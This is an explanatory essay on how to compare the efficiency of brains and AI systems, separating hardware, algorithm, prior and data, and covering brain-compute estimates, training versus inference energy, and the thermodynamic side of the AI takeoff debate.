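# Separating algorithm, hardware, priors and data in comparisons of brain and AI efficiency

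## What a brain-versus-AI efficiency comparison measures

The human brain and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now both answer questions, write prose and correct computer code. Both use energy to do this work, and both had to learn how to do it. A comparison of their efficiency measures how much each gets done relative to the resources it uses. Such comparisons appear in debates about electricity supply, proposals for new kinds of computer chip and forecasts of AI progress, and they often contradict one another.

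*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) calls biological brains "by far the most energy efficient computing devices that we know". It puts the human brain's power at about 20 watts, less than a millionth of what the largest supercomputer draws. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a conflicting claim in an interview that The Indian Express reported in *‘Humans use lot of energy too’* (2026). He argued that the fair test compares the energy a trained model needs to answer a question with the energy a person needs to answer it, and that AI has "probably" caught up already on that measure.

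Both claims can be true. A watt is one joule per second, so 20 watts describes how fast a brain uses energy, but not what it gets done with that energy. Altman compared the energy used to answer a single question and left out the energy used to train the model or educate the person. In June 2025 he put a ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, a figure that, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, predates GPT-5. That is about 1,200 joules, which a 20-watt brain uses in 61 seconds. A person who answers within a minute therefore uses less energy than the chatbot, while one who thinks for ten minutes uses about ten times as much.

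A researcher at Texas A&M made a blunter version of the 20-watt claim, comparing a data centre's billion watts with one brain's 20. By the same arithmetic, at 0.34 watt-hours per query, a billion watts covers nearly three billion queries an hour. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, objects that comparing watts in this way "neglects the relative throughput" of the two systems. He divided the brain's 20 watts by a speaking rate of about 200 words a minute and got 6 joules per word. Most of the twelve AI models he compared, running on commercial chips, needed less. For learning, however, he found that the brain was far more efficient.

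### One performance, one resource

Efficiency is performance per unit of one named resource. Five resources come up in comparisons of brains and AI: energy, operations, data, time and money. Engineers count operations in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. Because FLOP counts can have twenty or more zeros, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is three orders of magnitude more than 10^21 FLOP.

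Differences in energy use do not always match differences in cost or time. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five AI models on 220 professional tasks and measured the total energy used in each run. GPT-OSS 120B used 68% less energy than GLM 5.2, although the two cost nearly the same to run and took nearly the same time. In another test, a model running on eight chips instead of one finished 22% sooner but used 3.2 times the energy, and its work had almost the same value. The eight-chip system was therefore more efficient in time but less efficient in energy.

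Comparisons with people can also measure time and money without measuring energy. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) took 88.3% less time than human workers on tasks that both completed. The workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two of the agents cost $0.94 and $2.39. These figures cover all the tasks in the study, including those the agents got wrong.

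### Training, running and the two relations

Most of the AI systems in these comparisons are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through long chains of multiplications and additions. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers in those chains. People often compare a parameter with a synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell influences another, though Chiel and colleagues stress that the two have little in common physically. Training is the computation that uses examples to adjust the parameters until the network's outputs improve. Running the trained network, also called inference, is the computation that produces an answer. A brain doesn't have these separate phases and keeps learning while it works.

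A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The conversion from tokens to words affects estimates of energy per word. Olin-Ammentorp assumed two tokens per word. At three quarters of a word per token, his estimate of the AI models' energy use per word would be a third lower.

With these terms in place, two relations cover most of what follows. The first concerns energy:

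energy = operations needed ÷ operations per joule

The number of operations a task needs depends on the algorithm, the procedure by which a system learns or computes an answer. An algorithm that reaches a given performance with few operations has high compute efficiency, whatever machine runs it. A machine's hardware efficiency is the number of operations it performs per joule. If a task needs 10^15 FLOP and a chip performs 10^12 FLOP per joule, the task takes 1,000 joules. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the operations would reduce this to 100 joules, but so would a chip with ten times the hardware efficiency, so measuring the energy used can't distinguish the two improvements.

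The main difficulty with using the 20-watt claim as evidence about software is that energy use depends on both hardware and algorithm. If a brain does some task with a thousandth of the energy that an AI system needs, the difference might come entirely from better hardware, entirely from a better algorithm, or from any mixture of the two. Separating them requires knowing how many operations the brain performs. Estimates of that number differ widely, and Chiel and colleagues concede that the brain's efficiency per operation may stay unknown until someone defines a biological counterpart of the FLOP.

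The second relation concerns performance:

performance = f(algorithm, operations, data, prior)

Here f stands for a dependence that nobody can write out in full. Data are the examples or experience the system learns from. The prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before the first example. A prior can be inherited, from evolution or a designer, or acquired through earlier learning. A newborn's reflexes are an inherited prior. An adult who starts Spanish already knowing Italian has an acquired prior, and so does a network that someone trains on medical records after it was pretrained on much of the internet.

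The four terms can partly replace one another. A learner with a good prior needs less data, and a learner with little data can sometimes make up for it by computing more on each example. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given performance. A child who learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model reads is more sample-efficient with respect to words. The difference could come from the algorithm, the prior, the computation spent on each word, or other data that the word count omits.

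Researchers have fitted part of f for language models. Their formulas, known as scaling laws, predict a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. A scaling law describes models that share an algorithm and start from the same prior, so it cannot predict the error of a learner that differs in either, such as a brain, which differs in both.

### Why performance has to be equal

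The ratio of the resources two systems use shows which is more efficient only if both reach the same performance on the same test. For example, a program that prints the same sentence in reply to every question uses almost no energy, but it is not an efficient way of answering questions.

Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki (2026), in *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI*, estimated the carbon emissions of AI models repairing real faults in open-source software. GPT-5.3-codex emitted 10.6 times as much per task as the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but it repaired 81% of the faults while the smaller model repaired 25%, so it emitted 3.3 times as much per repaired fault. Even emissions per repaired fault do not compare the models equally, because there may be faults that the smaller model would never repair, however much computation it used. The estimates also count only the text that the models wrote. The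 text they read made up over 99% of the tokens, and including it could change the ratios.

A cleaner method is to let the weaker system use more resources until it performs as well as the stronger one. Ruf and colleagues did this with mathematics problems. With a single attempt, GPT-4.1-mini solved 44% and the larger GPT-4.1 solved 60%, with 4.2 times the estimated emissions. The researchers then had the small model criticise and revise its own solutions. After three passes it solved 59%, and the larger model's emissions were only 1.5 times as high, so most of the small model's apparent advantage had come from its lower accuracy.

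Measurements of algorithmic progress also depend on holding performance fixed. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to train an image-recognition network fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. This figure measures a gain in compute efficiency because OpenAI held accuracy fixed.

Comparisons with people tend to be less strict. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, calculated that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon per page than a human writer. They assumed that the AI's page was good enough for its purpose and did not test this, so the result compares pages regardless of quality. The result of a comparison also depends on which people the AI is compared with. Zeinali and colleagues first judged GLM 5.2 against experts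 who had worked alone, then against experts who had used AI themselves. The model's outputs and energy use stayed the same, but its net value per joule (the dollar value of successful work minus running costs, per unit of energy) fell by 70%.

An invented example shows how far the choice of test can swing a ratio. A company writes a program that diagnoses faults in one make of lift. On 100 faults, the program and an experienced technician each get 90 right. The program uses 1 joule per fault. The technician thinks for five minutes over each, which at 20 watts comes to 6,000 joules. Now vary the test:

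| Test | Program | Technician | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 faults in the make that the program covers | 90 right, 100 joules | 90 right, 600,000 joules | Program uses 6,000 times less |
| 100 faults, half of them in another make | 45 right, 100 joules | 90 right, 600,000 joules | Program uses 3,000 times less per right answer, but never reaches 90 |
| Learn the other make to the same standard | 500 hours of engineers' thought, 36 million joules | 10 hours with the manual, 720,000 joules | Technician uses 50 times less |
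| Advise the owner whether to repair or replace the lift | Cannot do it | Can do it | None exists |

All four rows describe the same program and the same person. The first row would support a headline about machines overtaking people, and the third would support one about the brain's astonishing efficiency. The first row is relevant to a buyer with a thousand lifts of one make. The third is relevant to someone who wants to know whether the program could acquire knowledge in a better way, but that reader should also take into account that its designers supplied nearly everything it knows.

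### Software headroom

Software headroom is how much more performance better algorithms and better use of data could get from the same hardware. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes it from two other sources of AI progress, better chip designs and the production of more chips. Forethought measures all three in effective compute, so software that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations counts as having ten times as many chips. In a note it describes as rough, Forethought estimates software headroom at about twelve orders of magnitude, starting from a comparison with the brain.

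The size of the headroom matters most if AI systems take over AI research. Eth and Davidson examine that case with a fixed stock of chips. Better software would make the automated researchers more capable, and they could then improve the software further without new chip factories. Progress might still peter out early, because each improvement is harder to find than the last or because experiments need chips. If it does not, the headroom limits how far software alone can carry it. This possibility also matters for regulation, since most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or the computation spent on training. Regulators would learn little from those quantities about a system that was improving on hardware it already had.

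### Five questions to put to a claim

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) argues that energy-efficiency figures for intelligent systems can be compared only under stated conventions. It asks researchers to report, among other things, the boundary of their energy accounting, the period it covers and how they made their estimates. Five questions serve a similar purpose for claims about brains and AI.

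1. Which performance? There should be a named test, and both sides should reach the same score on it.
2. Which resource, and where does the count stop? A brain uses about 20 watts and a whole body about 100. Tomlinson and colleagues charged the writer a share of an entire annual carbon footprint, which made a page cost 1,400 grams in the United States and 180 in India.
3. Learning or running? Where a figure includes learning, it depends on how many uses share the cost. Training accounts for 1.84 of the 2.2 grams that Tomlinson and colleagues assign to a ChatGPT query, on the assumption of a full retraining every month and ten million queries a day.
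4. Which prior? Altman added the evolution of the human species to the cost of educating a person, while Chiel and colleagues' 20 watts include none of it. Takahashi and Hayashi count only what a learner acquires beyond what it already held.
5. Which data? A count of words omits whatever a child learns by looking, touching and trying things out, and two learners who receive equally many words may receive very different ones.

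## Energy per operation and operations per task

A company runs a program that reads road signs in photographs. Each photograph takes 10^12 FLOP, and the company's old chip performs 10^11 FLOP per joule, so each photograph uses 10 joules. The company then runs the same program on a new chip that performs 10^13 FLOP per joule, so each photograph uses 0.1 joules. Energy use has dropped a hundredfold, but the algorithm still performs 10^12 FLOP per photograph.

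Suppose a programmer had also rewritten the program during the move, so that it needed ten times as many operations. Each photograph would then take 1 joule on the new chip, still a tenth of the original energy. Someone who saw only the electricity bills might think the software had improved, when it had become less efficient.

The ratio of a brain's power use to a computer's can mislead unless it comes with an estimate of how many operations the brain's work is equivalent to.

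### How many operations would match a brain

Carlsmith (2020) gave a widely used estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. He considered four methods for estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can.

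Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that pass between nerve cells, or neurons. Neurons send brief electrical pulses called spikes, which reach other neurons through synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith estimated that a neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. The simplest model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes one FLOP, and he allowed up to 100 to cover more complicated effects, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

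A computer model of the brain must also calculate when each neuron fires. This takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, depending on the model, which for 10^11 neurons again gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guessed that learning and the brain's other chemical and electrical signals would not push the total outside this range, though he counted learning among his largest uncertainties.

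The functional method estimates the computation needed for a job that one part of the brain does and a computer can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations per second, assuming that the retina detects edges and motion. Scaling this by mass, number of neurons or number of synapses gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Later researchers built neural networks that predict the retina's output signals, and Carlsmith scaled up from those networks and got 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He also scaled up from a network that classifies images, which he treated as doing a small share of the visual cortex's work, and got 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s using percentages that he called "very made-up".

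The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3×10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than that. This is a judgement about how brains compute, because a computer can in theory perform long calculations while erasing very few bits.

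The communication method compares how much information brains and computers move. Carlsmith reported two conflicting estimates without vetting them. The research group AI Impacts estimated 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain moves information no better than a V100, an AI chip that then cost about $10,000. That would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

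Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. Other calculations now commonly use the 10^15 figure. Multiplying it by the roughly one billion seconds of a person's upbringing and education gives the usual estimate of 10^24 FLOP for lifetime learning compute.

He describes the number more modestly, because none of the four methods gives the minimum the tasks require. He compares the problem to building a bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. Studying the old bridge might show you that 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one, but not how few a better design could use.

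*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter summary, lists reasons why the range could be too low or too high. One research team needed a seven-layer neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. Giving every neuron in the brain such a network would take about 2×10^21 FLOP/s. But many neurons seem to duplicate each other's work, so a model of every neuron may be far more detailed than the tasks require. Carlsmith found the reasons for lower numbers more convincing. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, estimates that one gaming GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip on which most AI runs) would be enough, which is lower than most estimates.

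### Operations per joule

Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, which at 20 watts comes to 5×10^13 FLOP per joule. The two ends of his range give 5×10^11 and 5×10^15. Forethought put AI chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule in March 2025. The brain's hardware is therefore five times as efficient as a chip on Carlsmith's central estimate and 500 times as efficient at the top of his range. At the bottom of the range, the chip is 20 times as efficient as the brain.

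The brain and the chip perform equally many operations per joule if matching a brain takes 2×10^14 FLOP/s, which is well inside the range of estimates. Anyone who says the brain is better hardware than silicon is therefore assuming that the true figure is higher. More efficient chips raise this break-even figure. A chip with 5×10^13 FLOP per joule would equal the brain at Carlsmith's central estimate.

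The chip figure is also uncertain, partly because Forethought did not state which precision it assumed. Chips perform more operations per joule on short numbers than on long ones. Carlsmith cites designs in which multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 3,000 transistors and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes more than 20,000, so the choice of precision could change the result several-fold. Chips also run below their rated speed when their arithmetic units have to wait for data. If a chip rated at 10^13 FLOP per joule draws full power but computes only 40% of the time, it delivers 4×10^12 FLOP per joule.

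Most estimates of the brain's power use fall between 10 and 20 watts. About 40% of that energy may go to upkeep, such as making proteins and fats, rather than to signalling, and excluding it would raise the brain's operations per joule by about two thirds. All these corrections are small compared with Carlsmith's range, which spans four orders of magnitude because we don't know how the brain computes.

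### Splitting an energy gap

An invented case shows how much this uncertainty matters for software. A person thinks about a problem for 100 seconds, which at 20 watts takes 2,000 joules. An AI system solves the same problem equally well and uses 2 million joules, a thousand times as much. If its chips perform 10^13 FLOP per joule, it carried out 2×10^19 FLOP. The thousandfold gap is the product of a hardware part and an algorithm part:

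| FLOP/s assumed for the brain | Brain's operations on the problem | Hardware part: brain's FLOP per joule ÷ chip's | Algorithm part: AI's operations ÷ brain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^15 | 1/20 | 20,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^17 | 5 | 200 |
| 10^17 | 10^19 | 500 | 2 |

If the brain's work amounts to 10^17 FLOP/s, hardware accounts for almost the whole energy gap, and perfectly copying the brain's algorithm would only halve the AI system's energy use. If the brain's work amounts to 10^13 FLOP/s, the chip uses less energy per operation than the brain, but the AI system loses this advantage by performing 20,000 times as many operations. The same energy measurement is therefore consistent with better software cutting energy use by a factor of two or by a factor of 20,000.

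The brain's 20 watts also do not affect the algorithm part. If the brain really used 200 watts, the energy gap would shrink from 1,000 to 100, and at Carlsmith's central estimate the hardware part would shrink from 5 to 0.5. The algorithm part would still be 200, because it compares two counts of operations. Engineers can count an AI system's operations without measuring its energy use, and Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate for the brain is based on synapses and spikes.

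### Weaknesses in the calculation

Carlsmith's figures describe the computing power needed to imitate the brain on a computer, at a level of detail that somebody judged sufficient. The brain itself does not perform FLOPs, although the table treats it as if it did. Carlsmith tests the approach on the V100, a chip that engineers understand completely. It has about 2×10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who knew only this might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The real figure is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

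A V100 draws roughly 300 watts, so the mistaken count would give it about 7×10^16 FLOP per joule, more than ten times the top of the brain's range. This kind of overcount makes the hardware look more efficient than it is and the algorithm less efficient. The brain's 5×10^13 FLOP per joule could contain the same error, since it depends on a judgement about which biological details matter for the tasks. One study that Carlsmith cites suggests that about ten variables describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. If a model needed only those variables, the number of operations would fall steeply, and much of the brain's apparent hardware advantage would be attributed to its algorithm instead, even though the estimate of its energy use had not changed.

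The split also changes with the task. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head might take five minutes, which is 3×10^17 operations if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. A chip does it with one FLOP, so the brain's algorithm is extremely inefficient on this task. Recognising a predator is closer to what the brain evolved to do, and its methods may be hard to beat there. Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain's methods to be close to the best possible on some tasks.

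Another weakness of FLOP/s is that they measure arithmetic and leave out memory. Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that a computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, but he adds that in practice something other than arithmetic often limits AI systems and brain simulations. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapse strengths in his brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

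A brain stores its long-term memories in the same place where it computes with them, while a conventional computer moves data back and forth between memory and processor. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the engineer Jacob Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations per second, and that a high-end GPU performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second but only about 10^12 memory operations. By these figures, the GPU is ten times as fast as the brain if a synaptic operation counts as arithmetic, but only a hundredth as fast if it counts as looking up a stored value. Because a synaptic operation is both, no single conversion rate between synaptic operations and FLOPs can represent it.

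The main difficulty in separating the brain's algorithms from its hardware is that they evolved together. A programmer can run the same program on different chips to separate the program's effect from the chip's, but the brain's algorithms have only ever run on neurons. Neurons are slow and unreliable, which rules out methods that need long chains of exact steps and favours methods that spread the work over many cells. Some operations may also need very few resources in one material and many in another. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who calculated that an analogue circuit can multiply two 8-bit values with four to eight transistors, against about 3,000 for a digital one.

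If the brain relies on low-energy physical operations like these, the number of FLOPs needed to imitate it reflects the properties of digital chips as much as those of the brain. A programmer adapting the brain's methods to silicon might drop everything that exists only to cope with noisy neurons, or might find that a step that uses almost no energy in a neuron takes thousands of operations on a chip. The hardware and algorithm factors in the table still multiply to 1,000, but how that total is divided between them depends partly on the machine chosen for the imitation.

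### Thermodynamics and takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, has used the brain's energy efficiency to argue that AI could improve enormously. This matters for the debate about takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. In a passage that *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* quotes, Yudkowsky points out that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. He estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. He takes this as a sign that biology is generally wasteful, especially in things it began doing recently, and concludes that a general AI could in principle be much more computationally efficient than a brain.

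Cannell replied that the brain is already close to the best practical hardware can do. It performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or 10^13 operations per joule, the same as Forethought's figure for AI chips. A millionfold improvement would leave 10^-19 joules per operation, which Cannell considers too little for reliable conventional computing, in which operations erase information.

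Whether Cannell is right depends on how many bits an operation has to erase. Forethought assumes about ten per FLOP, which gives a ceiling of 3×10^19 FLOP per joule, just high enough for the millionfold improvement. Carlsmith cites a count of 512 for an 8-bit multiplication in current digital designs, which would make the ceiling too low for that improvement. Cannell accepts that computers which avoid erasing information might do better, but he expects them to be larger, slower or more prone to errors. He infers that a sudden jump in hardware efficiency and a sudden takeoff are both unlikely.

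The trouble with both inferences shows up in a formula that Cannell himself uses. He treats the capability of an AI system as limited by a product:

intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules

Thermodynamics limits the energy used per operation, while an AI that rewrites its own code reduces the number of operations per task. Readers of Cannell's argument objected that rewriting a program does not change how much energy the chip uses per operation, so a limit on that energy cannot rule out a takeoff driven by software. Cannell replied that Yudkowsky himself had brought thermodynamics into the argument, and that Yudkowsky's scenario also involves a jump in hardware, through nanotechnology, once the software has improved. He acknowledged that his case against large software gains is less quantitative than his case about hardware.

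I.e. the objection defeats the step from energy to software in both directions.

Forethought's figures imply that AI chips are about three million times below their thermodynamic limit, a larger gap than the half-million Yudkowsky estimates for the brain. That doesn't mean the programs running on those chips waste operations by the same factor. Yudkowsky can still argue by analogy that because evolution left the brain physically inefficient, it probably left the brain's algorithms inefficient too. That argument has some force, but the half-million figure doesn't measure how inefficient the algorithms are.

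Cannell's reply has a similar gap, since a brain with nearly the best practical hardware might still run a poor algorithm. He doubts that the brain's algorithm is poor, but for reasons separate from thermodynamics. Evolution arrived at similar neural designs in several distant lineages, and AI researchers later rediscovered them. His energy argument works best against a takeoff that depends on much better hardware within days or weeks, because new GPUs take months or years to develop.

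### What a tight energy budget might have taught the brain

Energy use can still be evidence about algorithms. The brain evolved under a tight energy limit, so its algorithms may use little energy. Spikes, the signals that neurons fire, take a lot of energy. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, uses more than half of its energy to fire neurons and keep them ready to fire. An animal that can manage with fewer spikes needs less food, so natural selection should favour algorithms that do the same work with less activity.

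If neurons spike at most about once per second on average, most synapses are idle at any given moment, a pattern engineers call sparse activity. Most artificial networks are dense, meaning they multiply every input by every parameter it connects to, even when the input is zero and the result changes nothing. Cannell estimates that the brain's 10^14 sparse operations per second are equivalent to about 10^16 dense ones. If AI researchers could copy whatever lets the brain skip 99 operations in 100, they would gain a factor of 100 in compute efficiency, and the brain's low power use would have been a clue to better software.

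Existing chips may not deliver all of that gain, because skipping operations means fetching scattered values from memory, which GPUs do slowly. By Cannell's figures, the sparse version needs 10^14 memory operations for one second of brain activity, which take a GPU 100 seconds at 10^12 per second. The dense version needs 10^16 FLOP, which take 10 seconds at 10^15 per second, provided that the GPU uses each value it fetches many times. The dense version therefore finishes ten times sooner despite performing a hundred times as many operations. The chipmaker Cerebras, which sells hardware designed to skip zeros, claims that other hardware wastes 50 to 98% of its multiplications. That implies a possible saving of twofold to fiftyfold, but mostly for customers who switch to different chips.

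A tight energy budget could also have made the brain's algorithms worse in some respects. Slow, low-power neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to compensate by using many of them to represent one quantity, which a digital chip doesn't need to do. The pressure to save energy may therefore have removed some operations and added others. Researchers can test which of the brain's energy-saving methods are worth copying by training a sparse network and a dense one to the same accuracy on the same chip, then comparing the operations, time and energy each needs.

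## The cost of learning and the cost of running

A sparse network might use less energy to run than a dense one but more to train, so the better choice would depend on how often people use the network. The energy gap between brains and AI systems also depends on whether we compare learning or running. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of times the energy that a brain uses in its first 20 years, but a short chatbot answer takes about as much as a brain uses in a minute.

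### Four possible pairings

The energy a person uses to learn or to run can be compared with the energy an AI model uses for either, which makes four possible comparisons. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) over 20 years, or about 175,000 hours, and 0.33 watt-hours (Wh) in one minute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 310,000 MWh. For running a model, the table uses Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per ChatGPT query.

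| Human cost | AI cost | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Learning: 20 years, 3.5 MWh | Training: 310 GWh | AI uses about 90,000 times as much |
| Running: one minute, 0.33 Wh | Running: one answer, 0.34 Wh | About equal |
| Running: one minute, 0.33 Wh | Training: 310 GWh | AI uses about a trillion times as much |
| Learning: 20 years, 3.5 MWh | Running: one answer, 0.34 Wh | Brain uses about ten million times as much |

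Only the first two rows compare like with like. The third compares the resources a developer uses once to train a model with those a person uses to answer each question, and the fourth has the same problem in reverse. Even the first row doesn't give a ratio of efficiency, because the two learners end up with different abilities. Grok 4 can answer questions in more subjects than any graduate, but it can't cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen as a 20-year-old can.

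### Lifetime learning compute

Comparing the two learning algorithms requires counting operations. The usual figure of 10^24 FLOP for lifetime learning compute is Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s multiplied by about 10^9 seconds, the age of a 32-year-old. The ends of his range would give 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

The calculation became well known through a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. She wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, she treated the brain as a "proof of concept" that the amount of computation that trains a brain is enough to train a general intelligence. Her lifetime anchor assumes that training transformative AI takes as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32.

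Cotra did not expect 10^24 FLOP to be enough. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, reports that her median for the lifetime anchor was about 10^28 FLOP, and that she gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. One reason to choose a higher number is that machines are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, describes her anchors as "intuitively compelling guesses". No theory of learning implies that an AI system must use as many operations as a child.

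The 10^24 figure also counts all of the brain's activity as learning. Sleep may well contribute to learning, but controlling breathing presumably doesn't, and the brain spends much of the day using what it already knows. If only a tenth of its operations served learning, the figure would be 10^23.

### Estimates of AI training compute

AI training runs passed 10^24 FLOP some time ago. *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2.3×10^21 FLOP, about a four-hundredth of a human upbringing, and GPT-4 at 2.1×10^25, about 20 upbringings. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26. Epoch AI's summary of its main findings gives Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, or about 500 times the lifetime figure.

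An estimate for a newer model is about twice as high. Parekh's *AI: AI Loops 101* (2026) cites *New York Times* figures, based on Epoch's estimates, that put training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at "nearly an octillion" (10^27) calculations. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. But PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run lasted 90 to 120 days. To perform 10^27 FLOP in that time, each GPU would have to run at about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is plausible for a high-end chip, so the reports are at least consistent with each other.

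All these numbers are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI bases its figures for Grok 4 largely on public statements by xAI that it calls "often vague". When a developer discloses even less, Epoch AI sometimes works backwards from test scores. It did this for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, assuming that a model that performs like GPT-4 took a similar amount of computation to train. An estimate made this way can't show that one developer has a more efficient training algorithm than another, because the method assumes that their algorithms are about equally efficient.

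More computation doesn't guarantee a better model either. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less computation in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, assessments did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, even though xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model at the time.

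*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, dead ends and models the companies never released. Counting all of it would multiply the computing attributed to a model at least fourfold, but much of the additional work is closer to designing a learner than to teaching one.

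Like the energy gap for a single problem, the gap in learning is the product of two factors, the number of operations and the energy the hardware uses for each one. Over 32 years a 20-watt brain uses 2×10^10 joules, while Grok 4's training used about 1.1×10^15, or 56,000 times as much. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, the training performed 500 times as many operations as the brain and used about 110 times as much energy per operation. If the brain's work amounts to 10^17 FLOP/s, the training performed only 5 times as many operations but used 11,000 times as much energy per operation.

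### "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human"

In February 2026, Altman discussed two energy comparisons. He first complained that people compare the energy used to train an AI model with the energy needed "for one human to do an inference query", as quoted in TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient*. This comparison is the third row of the table, and he was right to call it unfair. He then said that training a human takes "20 years of life" and all the food eaten in that time.

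The second remark leads to a comparison of human learning with AI training, in which the human uses far less energy. The whole body uses about 100 watts, so a person needs about 17.5 MWh from food over 20 years. Training Grok 4 used as much energy as nearly 18,000 people get from food in their first 20 years.

Astra's training probably used more energy. To estimate the power that OpenAI's next model might need, Infobae assumes that a rack of 72 GPUs draws 140 kilowatts and adds 50% for cooling and other overheads. On the same assumptions, 100,000 GPUs running at full power for 90 to 120 days would use 630 to 840 GWh. Epoch assumes that chips in training average three quarters of their peak draw, which would lower the estimate to between 470 and 630 GWh, equal to the energy in the food eaten during 27,000 to 36,000 upbringings.

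The gap narrows when the human side also includes the energy used to grow food, heat homes and drive to school. Epoch AI divides total American energy consumption by 340 million people, which gives about 81 MWh per person per year. Over 20 years that is about 1,600 MWh, so Grok 4's training used as much energy as about 190 Americans growing up. This comparison favours the AI model because the American total includes factories, freight and offices, while Grok 4's 310 GWh covers only the data centre's electricity. Altman's appeal to human evolution concerns what a newborn inherits, not the energy used to teach a child.

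MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the remark. Gizmodo responded with sarcasm. TweakTown called the reply "bizarre" and wrote that AI's energy use dwarfs that of most other industries. That is an overstatement, since Ostrovsky puts AI at a few percent of American power consumption, well below air conditioning at 12%. Total use is still a serious concern, because data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year. Outlook Business reports that Altman called this concern fair in the same interview.

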